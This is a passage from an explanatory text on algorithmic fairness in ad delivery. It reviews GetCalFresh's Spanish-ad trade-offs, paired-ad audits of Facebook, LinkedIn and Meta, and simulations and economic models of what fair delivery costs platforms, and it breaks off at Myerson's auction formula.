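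Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023), ran separate English and Spanish search ads in the county in fall 2020. They alternated the two campaigns every four hours so that GetCalFresh wouldn't bid against itself. The extra cost of reaching Spanish speakers depended heavily on the bidding method. When Google's software tried to get as many applications as possible, each application through the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign. When it aimed for a set cost per application, the Spanish campaign cost 1.4 times as much per application.

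The researchers couldn't determine why Spanish ads cost more. Competition is one possibility, but fewer people may have been searching in Spanish, or Google may have misjudged the quality of Spanish ads.

The next table shows what GetCalFresh could get for its budget of about $400 a day under the more expensive method. Koenecke and colleagues estimated the results of mixed budgets by drawing a straight line between the all-English and all-Spanish results. The third row uses the same approach for the 23% target.

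| Budget spent on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the local population would therefore bring in about four more Spanish speakers and twelve fewer English speakers a day, reducing total applications by a fifth. The paper describes this as giving up six English speakers for each additional Spanish speaker, but its daily figures work out to about three.

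### Which trade the public prefers

Koenecke and colleagues then asked Americans how they would spend the money. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans online, of whom 1,532 passed attention and comprehension checks. Only 626 considered trade-offs based on the San Diego results. The rest saw invented trade-offs, including some in which English speakers were more expensive to reach.

Each person learned that Spanish speakers made up 23% of poor adults in San Diego. They then compared six ways of dividing the budget, in all 15 possible pairs. The table shows how many preferred the option with the most applicants in total, with answers weighted to match the US population.

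| Trade | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Less expensive (target cost) | 26% | 46% |
| More expensive (most applications) | 27% | 48% |

A majority of Democrats and a narrow majority of Republicans were therefore willing to give up some applications for a more balanced group. Raising the price barely changed the answers. Democrats most often favored the option closest to 23%, while Republicans' preferences were more spread out.

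A differently worded question produced the opposite result. The researchers asked people whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the trade-off they had seen). Most Democrats and most Republicans chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that dividing a budget is closer to the real decision, and that many people want a mixture, which they can't express by choosing between individuals. Their argument is reasonable, but six to one is also a harsher trade-off than in the daily figures, and the budget question gave people a 23% benchmark to aim for.

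Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, similarly concludes that people usually judge public programs by intuition rather than by weighing explicit tradeoffs, and that how they receive information is likely to affect their judgments. In the GetCalFresh survey, respondents also gave up nothing by favoring balance, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers didn't offer the survey in Spanish or recruit specifically among people who receive food assistance. The results are better evidence that many Americans will accept some loss of efficiency than of how much they would accept.

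After the study, GetCalFresh moved more of its Google budget to Spanish ads, aiming roughly for the local share of Spanish speakers. With a fixed budget, GetCalFresh still pays Google the same amount, but the change hurts the English speakers who would have applied if they had seen the ad.

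## Paired-ad audits of delivery

Outside researchers measured unequal delivery before they could explain it. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published her finding about Black names and Google ads for background checks, which Lambrecht and Tucker later followed up. Two years later, Datta, Tschantz and Datta found that female Google accounts received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out that it was impossible to tell from either study whether the cause was Google's algorithm, competition from other advertisers or users' behavior.

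### Changing only the ad

Lambrecht and Tucker had the same difficulty with their career ad, because they had no second ad to compare it with. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, got around this with paired-ad audits, in which they ran ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. Only the ads' content and the page they linked to differed. If more men than women were online that day, or if cosmetics companies were bidding heavily for women, both ads faced the same conditions. A difference in who saw the ads would therefore have to come from how Facebook handled the content.

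For most tests of gender, the researchers generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. Separate lists let the researchers repeat a test without bidding against themselves. They usually gave each ad a budget of $20 a day, asked Facebook to get as many clicks as possible, and stopped the ad after about six hours. Facebook then reported how many men and women the ad had reached.

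Facebook doesn't report reach by race, but it does report where viewers are. The researchers therefore uploaded a list of North Carolina voters that included only white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington, and only Black voters from the areas around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. A viewer in Raleigh was almost certainly white. A second list swapped the areas so the researchers could check whether they were measuring differences between cities instead of races. About 10% of the people reached were outside these areas, so the researchers couldn't infer their race.

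A list with equal numbers of Black and white voters doesn't guarantee an equal audience, because one group may be easier to match to accounts. In their 2025 audit of the Variance Reduction System, Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers but got an audience that was about 43% Black and 57% white. This matters less in a paired test, since both ads start with the same imbalance. The audit finds skew from the platform's handling of the content if one ad reaches 60% men and the other 40%, but not if both reach 60%.

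### Budgets and images

Before comparing different ads, Ali and colleagues ran a single ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people it reached with the smallest budgets and less than 45% with the largest. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach. It also meant that Ali and colleagues had to keep budgets equal in their other tests.

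The researchers then compared an ad that linked to a bodybuilding website with one that linked to a beauty and fashion website. With blank images and no text, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the other ad's was 40% men. Adding headlines and text made little difference. After they added pictures of bodybuilding and cosmetics, the first ad's audience was more than 75% men and the second's was more than 90% women.

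The gender gap in the audiences appeared from the start, before many people had seen the ads. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gap reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. Facebook evidently chose who saw the ads based on the pictures themselves rather than on how people responded to them.

To test whether software was analyzing the pictures, the researchers chose five that they expected to appeal to men and five that they expected to appeal to women. They then made 98% transparent copies, which looked like blank white squares on Facebook but still contained the image data. When the ads were open to all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the pictures meant for men and about 45% men for those meant for women. The results were nearly the same for the visible and transparent versions.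 With the smaller phone-number audiences, the gap was only about four points, perhaps because Facebook had fewer people to choose from.

Viewers couldn't have responded differently to squares that looked identical, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and used the results to choose an audience. The test can't show whether the software's predictions were accurate. They may have reflected or exaggerated real differences in what men and women had clicked on before.

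### Ads for jobs and housing

Ali and colleagues next advertised eleven kinds of job, linking each ad to real listings. They ran five versions of each ad, showing either a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours and targeted the same audience of North Carolina voters.

The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. For janitor ads, it was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. Most differences between jobs remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for making 55 comparisons.

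They also ran four housing ads, for cheap and luxury homes to rent or buy, and found little skew by gender. The audience ranged from about 73% Black for luxury rentals to 51% Black for cheap houses for sale. A generic ad that linked to Google's home page also reached a roughly 72% Black audience. The luxury rental ad's audience was therefore close to what any ad might have reached with that list, and the ad for cheap houses was the unusual one because it reached more white users.

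### Prediction or price

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) describe paired ads as the only known way to separate the effect of a platform's algorithm from market forces. Both ads face the same rival bids, which rules out the simplest market explanation. But those bids can still affect the two ads differently if one ad is stronger overall.

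In the earlier spillover example, the best rival ad was worth 0.04 for men and 0.06 for women, so a job ad worth 0.05 for every user won only the men. Suppose the employer runs a second job ad with the same $2.00 bid and quality score of 0.01, but the platform predicts a click rate of 3% instead of 2%, again the same for men and women. The second ad is worth 2.00 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it wins everyone. A paired-ad audit would find a large gender gap, even though the platform never predicted that men and women would behave differently.

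Price can't explain the most extreme results. If women cost more to reach, a weak ad will lose them, but a strong ad should reach men and women roughly in proportion to how many are available. It shouldn't reach an audience that is 85% women, as the cashier ads did. Even the largest budgets in the earlier test raised women's share only to a little over 55%. Price is a more plausible explanation for the housing ads. White users may have been more expensive to reach, and the ad for cheap houses may have been popular enough with everyone to reach more of them. In general, the smaller the gap between two ads, the less certain it is that the platform was predicting a difference between groups.

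### Equal qualifications, different workforces

Facebook could also argue that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. This could be a legal defense too, because US employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications that a job really requires. Imana and colleagues addressed this argument in a 2021 audit by pairing jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers, or in industries, with different shares of women. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's takes similar skills to delivering groceries for Instacart, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are more evenly mixed. If a platform shows the Domino's ad to relatively more men, differences in qualifications can't explain it.

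The researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They used neutral pictures, such as company logos, and spent up to $50 on each ad. They ran each test with three different audiences, for nine comparisons on each platform.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gap in the expected direction. On LinkedIn, only one was significant, and just barely. The table shows the results of one LinkedIn trial for each pair.

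| Job | Employer | Women in the workforce | Women's share of LinkedIn impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | 2% | 49% |
| Delivery driver | Instacart | Over 50% | 54% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | 19% (all staff) | 53% |
| Software engineer | Netflix | 35% (technical staff) | 53% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | 18% (car dealers generally) | 52% |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers | 62% (jewelry stores generally) | 46% |

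The workforce figures are approximate. For instance, the Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the ad was for a job in North Carolina. But the researchers needed only a clear difference within each pair.

To decide whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are women's shares of the two ads' impressions, p is their share of both ads' impressions combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. A value of Z above 1.96 in either direction counted as significant. For the delivery drivers in the table, the gap of 5.3 points gives a Z of about 1.6, so it could easily be chance. For the sales jobs on Facebook, Z was 11 or more.

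The Facebook result depends only partly on the goal the advertiser chooses. The researchers first ran the tests with a goal for which Facebook looks for people likely to act on the ad, such as by applying. When they repeated the tests with the goal of reaching as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant. An employer that chooses the second goal may therefore get less skew, but can't be sure of avoiding it.

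### Whether skew is inevitable

LinkedIn also holds auctions and favors ads that it expects to perform well, but its ad delivery did not appear to reproduce the gender makeup of an employer's existing workforce. This contrast between platforms suggests that the amount of skew depends on how a platform makes its predictions and what data it uses. If so, a platform might be able to reduce skew without giving up auctions or relevance optimization altogether.

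The LinkedIn evidence is weaker than the count of one in nine suggests. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location by building audiences of men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn also hides the location when very few people in a county see an ad, so the researchers couldn't assign a gender to 31% to 44% of the impressions in these trials. Each ad in the table had only about 300 to 500 usable impressions, so a gap had to be at least six to eight points to count as significant, and the audit could have missed a smaller skew.

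The choice of jobs may also have favored LinkedIn. A professional network can base its predictions on people's work histories, which would provide little basis for showing Domino's and Instacart driver ads to different people. The same system might still show lumber jobs mostly to men and nursing jobs mostly to women. The researchers excluded such differences to isolate the skew that is hardest to justify.

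We also don't know what LinkedIn's approach costs it in revenue. The researchers had no revenue data from either company, so LinkedIn may have been giving up profitable predictions, or Facebook's gendered predictions may have added little to its income.

### Ads for colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) later used the same approach to test for racial skew on Meta's platform. In the US, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public colleges, all of which offered online degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants.

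| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

The first tests used ads with matching text and a picture of each college's campus or its logo. Each pair ran twice, and the second run swapped the areas from which Black and white voters were drawn. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and the gap was significant in five. The gap that was not significant was between American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair whose student bodies differed least.

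The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads, which mostly showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. The gaps grew, and all three pairs now showed significant skew. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 points in a test with neutral pictures and 11 points in a test with the colleges' own pictures. Some of the skew in real campaigns therefore begins with the advertiser's choice of picture, and the platform amplifies the effect of that choice.

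These gaps are much smaller than those between lumber and cashier jobs, so differences in price could account for more of them. The researchers also tested only for skew in the direction they expected, which makes a significant result more likely, but their findings remained significant after they corrected for running several tests. Familiarity with a college could also affect the results, so the researchers tried to limit its effect by advertising to people in North Carolina, far from most of the colleges.

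Seeing more of these ads isn't necessarily an advantage, because studies have found that students at for-profit colleges earn less and default on their loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. To examine this risk more directly, Imana and colleagues advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The pairs involving Keiser and Grand Canyon universities differed in the same direction, and the gap was significant in two of the three pairs. Showing each college's ad to Black and white users at the same rate would remove this disparity, but it wouldn't make the worse colleges a better choice.

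Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads. The system didn't cover education ads, so these results reflect how Meta ordinarily delivered them while it was already correcting the delivery of other opportunity ads.

### Few ads, and no applications

Paired-ad audits are expensive for what they cover. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500, and the 2021 job audit cost close to $5,000 and took several months. Researchers also tend to choose ads they expect to produce skew, such as those for jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women. Their results show that skew can be severe, but not how common it is among all the job ads on a platform.

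Most of the audits have used American audiences. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, repeated the Facebook tests with European users in 2020 and found similar results. The campaign group Global Witness later ran job ads in several countries. Testing for race is harder outside the US because it relies on voter records that include race, which even in the US only a few states publish.

Researchers could instead infer race from people's surnames and addresses, but mistakes would hide some of the skew. In an invented example, suppose that a fifth of the people on a list labeled "Black" are really white, and a fifth of those on an equally long list labeled "white" are really Black. If Black users' true share of an ad's audience is s, the audit will measure it as

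0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

A real 10-point gap between two ads would therefore look like a 6-point gap. In simulations, Imana and colleagues found that such errors could make an audit miss real skew when the sample or the skew was small. They proposed estimating the error rate from people whose race is known and correcting for it.

None of these audits followed people beyond the ad to see who applied for a job or got one. They also couldn't test for equality of opportunity, which even a platform can only estimate. How much a person loses by not seeing an ad may depend on whether they find the same job elsewhere.

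### Newer audits with other designs

More recent studies cover more ads, real campaigns and other platforms, but they give up some of the control that paired ads provide. One of the closest to a paired test comes from the state agency whose Google ads Corpus and Koenecke studied. Alongside its 2024 campaign for clicks, the agency ran a second campaign with the same ads, search terms and budget, aimed at people who would go on to click a useful link on its website. Men received 55.0% of impressions in the first campaign and, by the same measure, 48.6% in the second.

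Men clicked more often in the first campaign, and women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website in the second. Google may therefore have favored whichever group was more likely to take the action the agency asked for. If so, an advertiser could reduce skew by choosing a goal closer to what it really wants. But Corpus and Koenecke couldn't see Google's bids or predictions, and the second campaign's weekly results varied in both directions.

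In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 110,000 ads that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections, excluding ads targeted by gender. Overall, men made up 54.1% of the audience. After adjusting for content, competition, age targeting and country, the researchers found that men's share of the audience was about 3 percentage points higher for populist parties' ads than for other parties' ads, making the gap between men's and women's shares 6.2 points wider.

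The study covers political ads rather than opportunity ads, but it suggests that skew also occurs in campaigns that researchers didn't design. It is weaker evidence than a paired-ad audit that Meta caused the skew, because the parties chose their own messages and budgets, and populist parties may have differed from the others in ways that the adjustments missed.

Other researchers have varied the user instead of the ad. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) set up automated TikTok accounts with men's and women's names and ages of 26 or 46. In their test of age and gender, run on 24 accounts in spring 2026, ads made up 34.5% of the videos shown to the younger accounts and 28.4% of those shown to the older ones. The difference between men and women was smaller and not statistically significant, and the types of ad were similar for both. This is weak evidence that TikTok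 treats men and women equally, because TikTok doesn't ask new users for their gender and may not have inferred it from a name. The researchers also didn't look specifically at opportunity ads.

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, studied the jobs that China's four largest job boards recommend to their users. These are recommendations rather than ads, but the boards similarly choose which openings to show to whom. The researchers created pairs of profiles identical except for gender. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less on average, asked for 0.9% less experience and came from smaller firms. The job descriptions also contained slightly more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. Most of the difference came from matching the text of job posts to the gender that new users had declared. Users' clicks and recruiters'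 responses contributed relatively little.

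## Simulations of what fair delivery costs a platform

Auditors can measure who sees an ad, but they can't make a platform rerun its auctions under a fairer rule to find out what it would lose. Baumann and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation, where they also knew how likely each person was to click, including people who never saw the ad.

### How the model works

The model treats delivery as one decision per user and leaves out the auction. Under the threshold rule from earlier, the platform shows the opportunity ad only when the chance of a click is above β/α, where α is what the platform earns from a click and β is what it would earn from the best alternative. The alternative could be another ad or unpaid content that keeps the user browsing.

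Suppose α is 0.2 for everyone, while β is 0.03 for men and 0.06 for women. The threshold is then 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15 for men and 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.30 for women. A man with a 20% chance of clicking sees the ad, but a woman with the same chance doesn't.

The number of people affected depends on how much click probabilities vary. Baumann and colleagues drew them from a power law, in which most people almost never click and a few click often. The share of a group with a click probability above t is

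1 − t^k

where k sets the group's overall interest. The average click probability is k ÷ (k + 1). With k = 0.05, the average is 4.8%, but half the group has less than a one-in-a-million chance of clicking. If k is 0.05 for both sexes, 9.0% of men are above their threshold of 0.15, and 5.8% of women are above theirs of 0.30. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 90 men and 58 women see the ad.

The researchers simulated groups of that size 30 times for each setting. Each time, they found the most profitable delivery with no fairness rule, then the most profitable delivery that met each fairness criterion. They measured the cost of each criterion as the percentage of utility the platform lost by meeting it. Utility here is everything the platform gains from these slots, including the ones it fills with other ads.

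| Scenario | Difference between men and women | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Women's slots are worth more to other advertisers | The same for every criterion |
| C | Women click less | Up to about 4% for statistical parity, about 0.01% for predictive parity |
| D | Both | Rises with small spillovers, falls with very large ones |

### When women's slots cost more

In scenario B, men and women are equally interested in the ad, so a delivery that meets one criterion meets them all. Because the groups are the same size, equal rates in effect make the platform add viewers in pairs, one man and one woman. With the values above, each pair takes up slots worth 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. If both people have a click probability of p, the pair brings in 0.4p, which exceeds 0.09 only when p is above 0.225. The platform therefore shows the ad to 72 men instead of 90 and 72 women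 instead of 58, which lowers its utility by about 0.2%.

The percentage cost rises and then falls as women's slots become more valuable. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, reran this scenario and found the largest losses when β for women was about 0.2 to 0.3. According to the formulas, the loss peaks at about 1.6%. As the slots become more valuable still, the percentage falls because the platform earns more from other ads, while its loss on the opportunity ad can't exceed what that ad was earning.

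### When women click less

Scenario C removes the spillover and lowers women's interest instead. In its most extreme version, the average click probability is 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women. Here α is 1 and β is 0.03 for everyone, so both groups have a threshold of 0.03. With no fairness rule, the formulas give these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who see the ad | 16.1% | 1.7% |
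| Share who see it, among people who would click | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Share who click, among people who see it | 28.9% | 27.8% |

Men are nine times as likely as women to see the ad, so the delivery badly fails statistical parity. But it already comes close to meeting equality of opportunity (the second row) and predictive parity (the third row), so enforcing those two criteria costs the platform almost nothing.

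Statistical parity requires a much larger change. Each pair of viewers, one man and one woman, now takes up slots worth 0.06. A man with a 7% chance of clicking brings in 0.07 on average, which covers both slots even if the woman never clicks. The cheapest way to reach equal rates is to show the ad to about 131 men instead of 161, and to 131 women instead of 17. The 114 additional women would produce about 0.15 clicks in total, and their slots account for almost 90% of the cost of parity. That cost is about 3.5% of utility according to the formulas, and Baumann and colleagues report an average of 4% from their simulated samples.

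Reaching statistical parity also undoes predictive parity. Among people who see the ad, about 34% of men now click but only 4% of women.

The low cost of the other two criteria depends on the shape of the power law. Above the threshold, women's click probabilities are distributed much like men's, but there are only about a tenth as many women. The result would be different if every woman were slightly less interested than every man, as in the earlier auction example, where all men had a 2% chance of clicking, all women had a 1.5% chance, and the ad reached every man and no women. Equality of opportunity fails completely there, and restoring it costs exactly as much as statistical parity.

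Fairness also costs more when more people are interested in the ad. Baumann and colleagues reran the scenarios with men's average click probability at about 28%, and costs rose because the rules changed the decision for more users. With women's average at 1%, the cost of statistical parity calculated from the formulas is about 6%.

### What the 4% is a percentage of

The 4% loss applies only to auctions in which the opportunity ad competes. Baumann and colleagues warn that such a loss could still be substantial in an industry with nearly $100 billion in annual revenue. But the industry would lose 4% of that, or about $4 billion, only if every auction included an opportunity ad with a very unequal audience. If opportunity ads competed in 5% of a platform's auctions (an invented figure), and those auctions were worth as much on average as the rest, a 4% loss in them would be 0.2% of the platform's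 total auction revenue.

The loss is larger as a share of what the opportunity ad itself contributes. By the same formulas, statistical parity removes about 8% of the platform's gain from having that ad to show as well as the alternatives. This comparison matters more if the platform tries to recover the cost from the employer who placed the ad.

### Leveling down

A platform can meet a rule that requires only equal rates by showing the ad to fewer men. The table uses scenario B again, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and a β of 0.03 for men. In the last two columns, the platform must also keep total impressions the same as with no fairness rule.

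| β for women | No fairness rule | Equal rates | Cost to platform | Equal rates, same total | Cost to platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 90 men, 58 women | 72 of each | 0.2% | 74 of each | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 90 men, no women | 27 of each | 1.4% | 45 of each | 1.7% |
| 0.40 | 90 men, no women | Nobody | 1.3% | 45 of each | 3.0% |

When β for women is 0.40, a pair of slots is worth 0.43 to the platform. The opportunity ad would bring in only 0.40, even if both people were certain to click. The most profitable equal outcome is to show the ad to nobody, so ninety men lose it without any woman gaining it. This happens whenever β for women is above 0.37, according to the formulas. In the simulation, the ad had already disappeared at 0.353, one of the ten values that Baumann and colleagues tried.

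In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that leveling down is a common result of how computer scientists define fairness. Most of the field's fairness measures track only the gap between groups, which shrinks whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) show that tightening a parity rule can even leave both groups worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that under most theories of justice, people's welfare matters as well as equality, and that people design fairness rules to help disadvantaged groups. Someone who valued only equality could accept a job ad that nobody sees.

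### Fixing the number of impressions

To stop the platform from reaching equality by withdrawing the ad, Baumann and colleagues hold the total number of impressions constant, as in the last two columns of the table. In the bottom row, 45 more women see the ad, and the cost to the platform rises from 1.3% to 3.0% because it gives up 45 slots worth 0.40 each.

The researchers describe this as moving the cost of fairness from users to the platform, but users still lose something, since 45 men no longer see the ad. To keep showing it to them, the platform would have to raise women's rate to match men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues favor this kind of solution, which they call leveling up, and propose setting a minimum rate for every group. In the model, showing the ad to 90 women as well as 90 men would cost the platform about 0.5% when β for women is 0.06, and about 6.4% when it is 0.40.

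A fixed total would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know how many impressions the ad would have received without the fairness rule, and only the platform could estimate that. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the platform might also pass its loss on to advertisers through higher prices. They recommend that auditors check whether the rates are equal, how the platform made them equal, and who paid for it. Imana and colleagues later looked for leveling down in real ads on Meta.

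### How far to trust the percentages

The model is more reliable about what causes the costs than about their size. Its most unrealistic feature is how well the platform can pick out people who will click. In scenario C, more than a quarter of the people who see the ad click on it, compared with less than 0.2% for Lambrecht and Tucker's career ad. The model's average click probabilities are plausible, but the power law creates a small group of users who are very likely to click, and no real platform could identify them so precisely.

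The model also assumes that the platform's predictions are correct, which makes it impossible for fairness to raise utility. If a platform underestimates women's interest, showing them the ad more often could bring in more clicks than it expects, and so make money. The audits of Facebook couldn't show whether its predictions were accurate.

Another assumption is that β is the same for everyone in a group. Suppose instead that half of women's slots are worth 0.03 and half 0.09, keeping the average at 0.06. With no fairness rule, about 65 women in 1,000 would see the ad instead of 58, because the platform could use the cheaper slots. The gap would be smaller to begin with, which is why Baumann and colleagues say real costs might be lower than in their simulations.

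Other simplifications could make the simulated costs lower than the real ones. The simulations have two groups of equal size, while a real rule may cover sex, race and age together, which leaves the platform with less freedom in choosing viewers. They also consider one opportunity ad at a time. If a job ad and a housing ad compete for the same woman's slot, giving it to one may make it harder to deliver the other fairly.

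Simulations that include the auction can still find that fair delivery costs a platform little. In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) designed an auction that maximizes revenue while limiting how unequally each ad reaches different groups. They found only a minor loss of revenue, even when they required perfect equality.

Finally, advertisers in the model have no budgets and never change their behavior. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) studies markets where advertisers can keep the money they don't spend. In one example, a job advertiser values a slot with one group at 1.5 and a slot with the other group at 0.4. A parity rule forces it to buy equal numbers of both. Each pair is worth 1.9 to the advertiser but costs 2, so it stops advertising. Nobody then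 sees job ads, other advertisers pay 1 per slot instead of 1.5, and the platform's income from the two slots falls from 3 to 2.

This outcome may be rare. It never occurred in the markets Peysakhovich and colleagues generated at random, where advertisers almost always spent their whole budgets. The researchers also tested a minimum level of exposure for the disadvantaged group, which works like a subsidy for showing job ads to its members. Few of the advertisers this minimum was meant to help ended up worse off. Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, go further by letting advertisers adjust their spending strategically.

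### Whether the cheaper criteria are fair

Predictive parity and equality of opportunity cost the platform little revenue in scenario C because they barely change who sees the ad. Men are still about nine times as likely as women to see it. That may be acceptable if women have less use for the job. But if fewer women click because employers have long kept women out of the field, then under both criteria past exclusion would justify showing the ad to fewer women. The pattern could also reinforce itself, since women who never see such ads have fewer chances to become interested. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how such feedback can amplify bias over time.

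Statistical parity avoids relying on clicks, but in this scenario most of the additional women it reaches have almost no chance of clicking. Whether that is worth 4% depends on what seeing an ad does for them. Baumann and colleagues assume that people benefit just from seeing an opportunity ad. Someone who scrolls past an ad for an apprenticeship may remember it later or mention it to a friend. But if the only benefit comes from clicking and applying, the platform gives up 114 slots for about a seventh of a click. The simulation keeps click probabilities fixed, so it can't show whether repeated exposure would make women more interested and so lower the cost of parity over time.

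A fairness criterion that doesn't match the real benefit can harm the group it is meant to help. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that when a revenue-maximizing firm must equalize what people gain, the worse-off group never gets less than before. That guarantee can fail when the rule equalizes something else. In the paper's example, everyone benefits from a loan, and a bank lends to two-thirds of one group and one-third of another, so the second group is worse off. But the bank already lends to all of the second group's reliable borrowers and only six-sevenths of the first group's. Equality of opportunity requires these two rates to match, and the bank loses the least money by refusing a seventh of the loans in the second group, which cuts the share of that group with loans from 33% to 29%.

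The same could happen with a job ad that benefits everyone who sees it. If fewer women than men see the ad, but it already reaches a larger share of the women who would click than of the men who would, equality of opportunity could lead the platform to show it to even fewer women.

When Quaresmini and colleagues extended the model to give weight to whether people understand an ad, equality of opportunity became the most expensive of the criteria they tested, though it still cost the platform no more than about 2%.

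## Economic models in which advertisers respond

The simulations by Baumann and colleagues keep the value of the best alternative ad, β, the same with or without a fairness rule. But β depends largely on what other advertisers bid, and they may bid differently once a rule is in place. Models that include competing advertisers give different results for revenue, and in one of them fairness increases the platform's revenue.

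### How fair advertisers produce an unfair result

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given purpose have similar chances. For example, two people can be similar as job candidates but not as shoppers.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. A grocery delivery service bids for Ana 75% of the time and for Ben 25% of the time, because Ana buys more groceries. Each advertiser is fair by its own standard. If the grocer wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job ad are:

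Ana: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 20%
Ben: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 60%

Dwork and Ilvento prove that whatever rule a platform uses to choose between competing ads, some advertisers that are fair on their own will be unfair together. Checking advertisers one at a time therefore can't show that a platform is fair.

They also propose a remedy in which the platform first picks a type of ad at random, and an advertiser of that type then decides whether to bid. If the platform tosses a coin, Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of seeing the job ad. But the slot stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser doesn't want it, so in this example the platform would fill only 65% of its slots instead of 90%.

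Later work found other problems with applying individual fairness separately to each type of ad. Ilvento, Jagadeesan and Chawla (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, point out that an advertiser could split one job ad into several and pose as several advertisers. If the standard allowed a gap of 5 percentage points per ad, ten ads for the same job could have a combined gap of 50 points. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, report that when some users attract more competition than others, no auction can meet this standard and also guarantee good results overall. In some of their examples, meeting the standard leaves every user worse off. They would instead let users choose which categories of ads they want, and require fairness within each category.

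Fairness between groups is easier to measure, but it can hide the same problem. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, sellers of household goods bid heavily for new mothers. An employer notices that its job ad reaches too few women and raises its bids for women. The ad then reaches more women without children, but the employer is still outbid for the mothers. If half of 100 women are mothers, the employer could match a 40% rate among men by reaching 40 of the 50 other women and no mothers. It may be unable to detect this because employers often can't collect data on who is a parent.

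### Changing the auction

Celis and colleagues keep the auction but adjust the bids. In their model, the platform maximizes revenue while keeping each group's share of an ad's audience within set limits, such as at least 40% women.

Their starting point is the revenue-maximizing auction that the economist Roger Myerson described in 1981. It ranks advertisers by an adjusted bid:

adjusted bid = v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v)

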